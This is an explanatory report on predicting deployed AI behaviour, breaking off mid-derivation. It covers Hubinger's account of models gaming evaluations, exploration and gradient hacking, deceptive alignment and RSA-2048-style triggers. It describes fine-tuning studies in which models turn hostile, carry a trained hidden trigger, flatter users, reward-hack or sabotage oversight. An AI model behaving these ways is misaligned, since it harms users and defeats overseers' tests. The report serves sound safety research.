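# Predicting how a deployed AI system will behave from its training and its deployment conditions

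## What a forecast of a deployed model's behaviour requires

Forecasting a model's behaviour means estimating what it will do, and how often, once people are using it. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text, and increasingly computer commands, one small piece at a time. The companies that train them (developers) need forecasts to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Regulators and firms that build products on someone else's model also have an interest in them. A forecast requires information about both how a model was made and the circumstances in which people will use it. Developers usually know a great deal about the former and much less about the latter.

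### How developers make a model, and what deployment adds

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a vast body of text to a neural network, which is a large array of numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no settled way of answering a question. The developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the conduct they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, some process scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from another model that imitates those people's judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether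 a piece of code runs.

Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A developer can train a model towards such a document by generating examples that follow it or by scoring answers against it. The model's training principles are what anyone knows in general about the data, the methods and the written rules. They are less informative than they sound because each stage of training shifts the probabilities of outputs in the situations it covered, rather than installing a rule that the model must obey. Developers find out how far the shift carries over to other situations mostly by testing the model.

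When the model is deployed in a product, the firm that runs the product (the operator) places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. The operator may also supply tools such as a browser or a code editor, and a model that acts over many steps through tools is called an agent. Users bring their own requests and documents, and their interactions with the model range from a single exchange to tasks that run for hours. Filters may block certain outputs, and the developer may or may not monitor use. Changing any of these deployment conditions can change the model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing.

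### Capability and propensity

Most AI testing measures capability, which is what a model can do. Behaviour in use also depends on propensity, which is what the model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age group. Its schedules are unfair or wasteful even though it could produce better ones.

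Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. More ability never hurts, so the standard model of test performance, borrowed from educational testing, makes the chance of success climb steadily with ability θ:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here b is the difficulty of the test item, a sets how sharply the chance climbs, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, too much and too little can both be wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one (leaving out a scaling factor):

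$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a model must choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average the options are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. The choice depends very little on arithmetic ability. A model with too much risk aversion takes the certain 10 dollars, one with too little gambles on the 500, and only one with moderate risk aversion picks the best option, the 50% chance of 30 dollars.

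The same team then tried to shift propensities with system prompts. They gave twelve language models prompts that urged a bias at seven strengths, from −3 to +3, and estimated the resulting propensity from the models' answers. For most combinations of model and trait, the urged and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher, though the correlation for GPT-4o on introversion was only 0.60. Perhaps this mostly shows that models follow instructions. But it also means that a measured propensity belongs to a model together with its system prompt, and a figure for the model alone may not hold once an operator adds a prompt.

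Information about propensities slightly improved predictions of whether a model would answer a test question correctly. The researchers trained a statistical predictor to estimate this with and without that information, using six ordinary benchmarks not designed around personality traits. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Propensities added 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen in training and 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero, on familiar ones. These results concern exam-like questions, where capability should matter most. The researchers expect propensities to help more in long agent tasks and social settings, which they did not test.

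The instruments for measuring propensities are at an early stage. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, released rubrics and 8,376 machine-written test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. When a second language model re-rated the items blind, its answer matched the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. This comparison checks the items and does not measure any AI system's propensities.

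### A forecast is a rate under stated conditions

A usable forecast names a behaviour, the conditions, and a misbehaviour rate, which is the share of responses or tasks in which the behaviour occurs under those conditions. "The model is safe" is not a forecast, because no particular observation would contradict it. The same model can look excellent or poor depending on whether the rate is measured per response or per task. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 steps and an agent's tasks run to 100 steps each, about one task in 100 contains the fault, assuming the steps are independent.

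Use is never uniform, so the overall rate is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each context is:

$$R = \sum_{c} w_c \, r_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of use that falls in context c, and $r_c$ is the rate of the behaviour in that context. Take a product in which 99% of use is chat, with one failure in 100,000 responses, and 1% is agent work, with one failure in 100. Per 100,000 uses, the overall rate is

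$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1000 \approx 11$$

Now let agent work grow to 10% of use:

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 1000 \approx 101$$

Failures have become about nine times as common, though the model hasn't changed. Even at the start, agent work made up 1% of use and produced 91% of the failures. Eliminating every chat failure would have reduced the total only from 11 to 10. A careful test with 10,000 chat prompts would most likely find no failures, since the expected number is 0.1.

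The formula's two sets of unknowns, the shares and the rates, require different kinds of knowledge. Knowing the principles a model was trained on helps in estimating the rates, but the shares depend on prices, which customers sign up, and what new tools make convenient, so a developer could understand its model perfectly and still get the shares wrong. The shares also depend partly on the rates, because people bring more of the work that went well last time and stop asking for what failed. A forecaster also has to choose which contexts to include, and the sum omits any that nobody thought of.

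Ordinary safety tests are useful for finding a model's faults but nearly useless for estimating how often those faults will occur in deployment, because testers choose prompts that are hard or likely to provoke a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add that tests cover too little of actual use and that models sometimes recognise them as tests. Their remedy at OpenAI is deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations using the unreleased model.

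### How predictable a system is

The "Predictable AI" research programme starts from the observation that average performance doesn't show when a system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each have an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another does worse as fog gets thicker. To predict how two others will perform, a forecaster needs to know both the road and the fog. The last two fail in patterns that neither variable explains in any simple way. A passenger would prefer the car that does worse in fog, because she can take the train on foggy days.

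The programme turns this into a definition. Let a predictor $\hat p$ estimate the chance of a good outcome V when user u gives request i to system s. Unpredictability is then the expected error of the best predictor that one can afford:

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V \mid i,s,u),\, v)\big]$$

F_b is the family of predictors available within a budget b of data and computing power, v is the actual outcome, and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Predictability depends on the forecaster, so a behaviour that looks random may become predictable once someone finds the right variable. Some error can remain for every forecaster. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

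In one of the programme's examples, researchers predicted whether software agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a competition. Predictions based only on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, lowered it to 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing the agent, and the rest came from knowing the situation.

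The programme aims to find a system's "validity envelope", the set of conditions in which a predictor can forecast with confidence that the system will work. This requires success as well as predictability, since a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable. An operator who can recognise a bad context in advance can refuse it, which reduces its share in the sum above to zero. One team did this with GPT-3 on data-formatting jobs. By rejecting jobs that their predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. But formatting jobs have right answers and measurable features, and it is much less clear which features of a conversation would indicate that a chatbot is about to flatter someone.

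### Testing the forecaster

All this leaves open whether a particular developer can forecast its own model. Alan Chan, of the research institute GovAI, proposed to examine that directly. His "prediction evaluations", which Chan (2024) sets out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, put the forecaster to the test along with the model. He takes a hypothetical licensing scheme as his example:

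1. The developer submits a model together with the results of its initial tests.
2. The regulator builds a further set of tests, in the same category of task but with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer's staff go into a monitored environment where they cannot run the new tests on the model.
4. The regulator describes the new tests to them in detail.
5. For each test, the staff predict whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
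6. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

The limits in the third step are necessary because without them a developer could run the tests and report the answers. Chan lists ways to tighten the limits: describing the tests only in outline, providing fewer initial results, or restricting the forecasters' time, computing power or access to the model. But if the limits are too tight, even people who understand a model well will fail to predict the results.

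Chan treats accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign that the forecaster understands the model poorly, which is fair if about half the answers are yes. But if the model passes 95% of the tests, a forecaster who always says "yes" scores 95% without understanding the model at all. Chan's idea of a comparison group deals with this, because the developer has to beat people who make the same predictions knowing only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. He also notes that some errors are worse than others, since a developer who underestimates a dangerous capability may release something harmful. But a regulator who punishes underestimates more heavily encourages developers to overestimate everything, so he suggests marking the reasoning as well as the answer, or penalising forecasters who repeatedly overestimate.

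Chan's main doubt about his proposal is that a developer who is unsure how far its test results carry over could just run more tests. If those also come out well, the developer may be justified in trusting the model, even if some individual results surprised it. Another doubt is that forecasting skill may hardly vary between developers. If nobody can predict test results, a single study could show that, and there would be little point in examining each developer. The first doubt seems decisive where tests are easy to run and resemble real use. It is weaker where the conditions that matter are too many, or too unlike the laboratory, to test, and Chan himself thinks real conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing. His proposal also covers only half of the forecast. It concerns how the model behaves under given conditions and explicitly leaves aside which conditions will arise, so a developer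 could do perfectly on the assessment and still miss the ninefold increase in the example above.

### When the tests themselves may mislead

Chan's scheme scores predictions against test results, which it treats as the truth. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asks what has to hold before a test result can be treated that way. He distinguishes capability tests from what he calls alignment tests, which measure under what circumstances a model would actually try to do something (its propensity, in this report's terms). He then sorts evaluations by the assumption each one depends on.

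| Type of evaluation | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, without fine-tuning | Gives tasks to the model as it is and records the output | The model is not gaming the test |
| Behavioural, after reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for success at the task, then measures success | No "exploration hacking": the model does not avoid every successful attempt and so leave nothing to reward |
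| Behavioural, after fine-tuning on examples | Trains on sample answers from the same pool as the test questions, then measures success | No "gradient hacking": the model cannot steer the changes that training makes to it |
| Understanding-based | Examines how well the developer understands the model | Hubinger enters three question marks |

He expects fine-tuning on examples to stay trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability, because a model would need very detailed knowledge of its own training to steer it. But fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning on the task, shows what a model can do after being trained to do it. Propensity, meaning what a model does by default, therefore has to be measured mainly with behavioural tests that don't use fine-tuning. These are the easiest to game because no training process penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can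 give whatever answer suits it.

Hubinger thinks a model has the advantage over an evaluator who tries to make a test realistic, because checking a sign of the real world can be far easier than forging one. His example, which he takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has managed to factor it. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which it could verify by multiplying them and which no evaluator today could supply. The example shows that no test can reproduce some triggers, but it doesn't show whether training tends to produce models that have them. Hubinger considered it quite likely that training would produce "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training as a means to some other end. Ordinary tests work better for faults that don't require deceptive alignment, such as flattery or invented citations. Even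 then, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can lower the measured rate of a fault without any long-term plan. Researchers have since measured evaluation awareness in several models.

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposes that safety standards test developers' understanding of their models as well as the models' behaviour. Developers would have to show that they know what sort of model they got and why they got it, and the requirements would rise as models grew more capable. One reason is that an examiner has to outwit a deceptive model to catch it, whereas a developer who prevents deception from arising may never have to. Hubinger also fears that once behavioural tests become the official standard for safety, companies will have little reason to do more.

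Chan admits that nobody knows how to measure understanding. He wants a standard that does not prescribe a method and that would be enough to catch dangerous failures, but he has no clear example of anyone understanding a model that well. Prediction is one of the candidates he considers, and he sees two problems with it. Skill at predicting a model on testable tasks may not transfer to the untestable case that matters. A forecaster can also succeed without insight, for instance by training a similar model and watching what it does. The second problem matters to Chan because he wants accurate predictions to be evidence of understanding, but it hardly matters to a developer who wants a rate of everyday misbehaviour and can use a good forecast however it was made.

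A much stricter version of the prediction test met the same objection. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), a forum post, proposed requiring developers to predict a model's next-token probabilities on hundreds of unseen prompts, within a set tolerance and without running the model. Its author conceded that developers probably couldn't do this even for a two-layer network with 6.3 million weights. Hubinger replied that if a deceptive model imitated web text almost perfectly, anyone with another good imitator of web text could predict its behaviour until it detected an opportunity and stopped imitating. The author soon agreed that passing the test would not be enough to show that a model was safe. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement altogether for an unrelated reason: he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment.

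In a comment under his own post, Hubinger suggested a more modest requirement, that developers explain each failure after it happens. He thought a company that could explain exactly why every past failure happened would have met a fairly high standard. The idea works only if people can recover from the failures.

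## Training on insecure code: a known dataset with an unforeseen effect

In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the research nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code had made it hostile to humans. GPT-4o was then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the result was a "totally accidental finding", although the researchers had chosen the training data themselves and could read every example in it.

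### The experiment and its controls

The training set held 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without disclosing it to the user. The data contained no instructions to insult people or advocate violence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the dataset and reproduce the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

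Betley's team then asked the fine-tuned model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the original tests, lists 24 main questions, including some variants that ask for the answer in a data format or a code template. Another 48 questions are "preregistered", meaning they were fixed before anyone saw the answers, and cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold is there so that a model that has broken down and writes gibberish isn't counted as hostile.

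The fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to non-coding questions, according to Kowatek's news report *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. When asked for a wish, one such model answered that it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The questions were picked to provoke hostility, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most later studies copied the original test, and that its rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and scoring thresholds. When they tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, they found that models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently.

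Control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not itself the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes, so flawed code alone isn't sufficient. In the original data, the user wants working software and gets code with a hidden vulnerability, whereas in the teaching version the same kind of code is an honest answer to the request.

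For the remaining control, the team trained models to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, those models were hostile when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have measured a misbehaviour rate near zero and passed the model. Hubinger's example of a trigger that no evaluator can supply was hypothetical, but these researchers deliberately trained a real trigger into their models.

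### What other researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the team's description of the survey, in which respondents judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, a member of the team, cited the survey when a commenter called the outcome straightforward, and *On Emergent Misalignment* sides with him against the people who claimed on Twitter to have expected it.

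This is decent evidence that experts who knew how fine-tuning works and what was in the dataset did not expect this outcome, even when they saw it on a list. But the survey is a weak test of forecasting because it asked for ratings of surprise instead of probabilities. Someone who gave the result a 5% chance and someone who gave it one chance in a million might both tick "highly surprising", and their answers would be scored the same. The mention of Hitler could also surprise someone who fully expected the model to get worse in some general way.

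Selection bias is a bigger problem. The survey exists because the experimenters had accidentally found a result that surprised them. If people ran such surveys only after accidental discoveries, experts would look like poor forecasters even if they were right about nearly every ordinary training run. The kind of prediction evaluation Chan proposed would choose cases without regard to how surprising their results were.

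Ordinary training runs seem fairly predictable, at least in their intended effects. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used facts about the dataset and a short trial run to forecast a model's task score after fine-tuning. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the true score, though all the runs used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Betley's result, by contrast, was a side effect that nobody had a measure for until it appeared.

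### The persona account

The most popular explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pretraining text, including villains and people who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on insecure code reinforces whatever makes the model more likely to write such code. Strengthening a malicious persona has this effect, and it also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely.

OpenAI's researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these lists down into components, or features, of which only a few are active at any moment, so that people can often work out what each one stands for. The researchers proceeded as follows:

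1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text.
2. They ran the test questions through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They added each feature artificially to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations, to see whether it suppressed them.
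4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the pretraining passages that activated each one most.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it talk like a comic-book villain, and the change in the feature separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Several other features responded to sarcasm.

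The same team showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Only training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and it did so in every field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. For health advice, 25% bad data was enough to cause misalignment, but code required 75%.

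The toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. In models trained on mixed datasets, it rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the test questions still showed no misalignment. But the researchers measured it in models that had already been trained on the data, so a forecaster can use it only after someone has trained the model.

### Why one added sentence changes what a model learns

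A different line of work explains the teaching control. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began every training example with a short system prompt that openly asked for the unwanted trait, then removed the prompt when they tested the model. Models trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" learned to write insecure code but showed far less broad misalignment than models trained without it.

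The explanation turns on how training adjusts a model. For a request x with training answer y, fine-tuning reduces the loss

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

which is large when the model finds the answer improbable. Suppose an ordinary assistant gives a sabotaged answer with probability 0.01. The loss is 4.6, and training pushes hard on the weights. One way to lower the loss everywhere is to become the kind of assistant that sabotages people. Now add a sentence s that requests sabotage, and suppose the probability rises to 0.5. The loss

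$$L_s = -\log p(y \mid s, x)$$

is only 0.7, so there is much less pressure on the model to change its general character. What it does learn may stay attached to the sentence. An explicit request for insecure teaching material would work in the same way, because it makes the flawed answer unsurprising.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. A placebo prompt that was worded much like an effective one but did not mention the flawed code failed to prevent misalignment. They also taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit sentence. The same method worked much less well with Alice, a character they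 had taught the model to associate with capitals.

If this account is right, sentences that bring out a trait more strongly in the untrained model should protect better during training, which a developer can easily check. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that pattern, with exceptions. In a toy experiment with traits such as playfulness and brevity, some sentences pushed a trait below the intended level. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out broad misalignment often fail to do so, perhaps because the model refuses, and that finding a better prompt required trying ten rewordings. Tan and colleagues found that changing a single word could make a large difference, with "malice" protecting better than "evil". Some inoculated models became misaligned again under a system prompt that only mentioned writing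 code, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Cases that the explanations did not settle

Some results cast doubt on whether a developer could use the persona account to predict if a new dataset will bring out a bad character. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggested that the model "perceives" ill intent in such answers, but only after seeing the result. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) repeated the test and found that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Another group had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

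The effect also varies across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and stopping training early usually avoided it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers in the training data. A developer could hardly have predicted from the persona account that answer length mattered.

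Good behavior earlier in training doesn't guarantee good behavior after fine-tuning either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI misbehaved less than other models at first, but became emergently misaligned like the others after harmful fine-tuning.

A model can also learn reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. Developers don't intend this, so it is closer to real practice than a dataset of deliberate sabotage. OpenAI researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found no misalignment on their main questions, though the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports broader misalignment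 from the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Both results fit the idea that learning to cheat can spread to other conduct, but a developer can't use that idea to predict how far it will spread.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and dispute the persona account itself. They rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code, and the insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across such changes of format. They also compared fine-tuned models with models that only had a system prompt telling them to be evil. The fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions that resembled the training data, while the prompted models showed no such consistent pattern. If fine-tuning switched on a general evil character, both groups should have misbehaved on the same sorts of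 question.

### Forecasts from the data alone

A persona can also be useful to a forecaster if it leaves a trace in the data that someone can measure before training. One method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers run a model once with a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as evil, and once with a prompt that asks for its opposite, and subtract the average activations. The difference v is a direction associated with the trait. To project a dataset onto it, a forecaster feeds the training answers $y_i$ and the untrained model's own answers $y'_i$ to the same requests through the model, and measures how much further the training answers lie in that direction:

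$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here a denotes the activations. A large Δ suggests that fine-tuning on the data will push the model towards the trait. The method works only if the direction exists before fine-tuning and still represents the same trait afterwards. This is plausible because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model.

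In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast a model's behaviour without first choosing a trait. They average the untrained model's activations over the whole training set, add a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers test questions, and use the altered answers as the forecast. They tested the method on data with a hidden bias towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had filtered the data until it looked unrelated to the bias. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the favoured item. The last column gives the multiplicative error, the factor by which forecast and outcome differ.

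| Hidden bias in the data | Before training | Forecast | After training | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 1.2 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 1.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 4.5 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 24 |

Two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but would have led a developer to expect a mild lean, whereas the model named Reagan almost every time. The New York forecast has the wrong direction. The researchers tried multiples between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as their prediction. Nobody can make that choice before knowing the outcome, so these are not quite forecasts. For insecure code, the method gave 44.9% unsafe answers to attack-style prompts, against 45.4% in the trained model. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already gave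 40.8% and training on secure code gave 47.9%, more than insecure code.

Li and colleagues report a much stronger relationship. They took 822 questions from real chatbot use that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before training the model, they measured how far its activations for each question lay from its average activations for the harmful training data. After training, the model tended to give worse answers to the nearer questions. The rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical orderings), averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

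That number makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers sorted the questions into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which smooths out much of the noise. They also reported whichever layer of the network gave the best fit, though many other layers showed the pattern too. More importantly, the method assumes that the data cause misbehaviour and predicts only which questions will bring it out. Harmless datasets have averages too, so a developer can't tell from distance alone whether a dataset is a cause for concern.

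Distance also poorly predicts the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question produced spreads of 51 to 74 points in a model's average evilness score, on a 100-point scale, and distance barely correlated with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12). Li and colleagues achieved correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with a direction fitted to the scores of the misaligned models. Fitting this direction requires the trained models, so it can predict an existing model's scores on new wordings but not the result of training a new model.

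### Scores on new models and new datasets

The fairest test so far comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 failure modes, such as deception and flattery. The forecasting task is to predict whether a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common in a given model, beyond the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes. They built their forecasting system on results from the weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets that were also absent from those results.

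The system has a language model inspect the dataset and rate how consistently it pushes towards each failure. A simple formula then combines four numbers:

$$p = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1\alpha + \beta_2\gamma + \beta_3 B + \beta_4 b)$$

Here α is how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs, γ is the rating for the failure in question, B is the highest rating for any failure, and b is how often the untrained model already fails. The weights β come from the earlier runs. The data affects the prediction almost entirely through B, so a dataset that is bad in any one respect generally raises the predicted rate of other failures too, consistent with the 2025 experiment.

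It reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. This is a real but modest improvement over answering "22%" every time, the approximate share of test cases that were positive, which would have given a Brier score of 0.17. Leading language models that just read the examples and gave a probability did far worse, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, although emergent misalignment was well known by 2026. Models that forecast their own behaviour had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

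Knowing more about the training can make a language model's forecasts worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted how the loss would fall during fine-tuning, a much simpler quantity than behaviour. On one group of runs that repeated the data several times, Claude Opus 5's skill score dropped from 0.565 to 0.007 once it received the full training details. It predicted a fall 2.7 times as large as the real one, apparently because it reasoned that repetition leads to memorisation, which is true in general. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same details, adjusted its predictions less and improved slightly.

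Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, asked more broadly how strengthening one trait through training affects others. They strengthened each of 24 traits in three models and measured the spillover onto the other 23. For fine-tuning on example answers, the forecasts correlated with the observed spillover as follows.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
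|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning carried out on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average spillover from training other traits into the same model | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, working from the test definitions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples chosen to teach no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
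| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts without seeing any results, so its position was the closest to that of the researchers in Betley's survey. Its forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that every training run has the same effect as training on nothing in particular. The top entry is useful to a developer who can first train another model on the same data, but that is closer to running the experiment than to predicting its result. It also depends on using the same training method. The spillover from reinforcement learning correlated only 0.42 with the spillover from fine-tuning on examples, even though both targeted the same traits. Hunter and colleagues take this as evidence that personas explain part of the spillover, but far from all of it.

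The surprising results were often the ones a developer would least want. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, although cooperativeness in a person would suggest the opposite. Training models to claim sentience made them more inclined towards self-preservation. The experiment used one run per combination and a single judge model, so the results for individual pairs may not hold up.

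Emergent misalignment is now partly predictable. Given a dataset with a recognisable fault and a list of possible failures, a developer can forecast which failures are likely with useful but unreliable accuracy. The evidence for this comes from small fine-tuning sets and multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but in longer simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

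Nobody has shown that these methods can forecast a kind of failure that isn't on the list. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by withholding some failure modes while building the system and checking whether it still raises an alarm. This test would be much closer to the situation in early 2025, when no one training a model on insecure code had a reason to check how it answered questions about Hitler.

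## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: written rules and good test scores did not predict flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had already identified this fault before the release, unlike the hostility that followed training on insecure code. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it.

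OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" on his blog. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and described the training, the tests and the decision to release. Neither gives test scores or the weights used in training, so outsiders have to take the company's diagnosis largely on trust.

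### How reasonable changes added up to flattery

By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each one, staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

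The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

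A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose training adds up several reward signals $r_k$, each with a weight $w_k$. The model learns to be frank or flattering depending on the total advantage of a frank answer:

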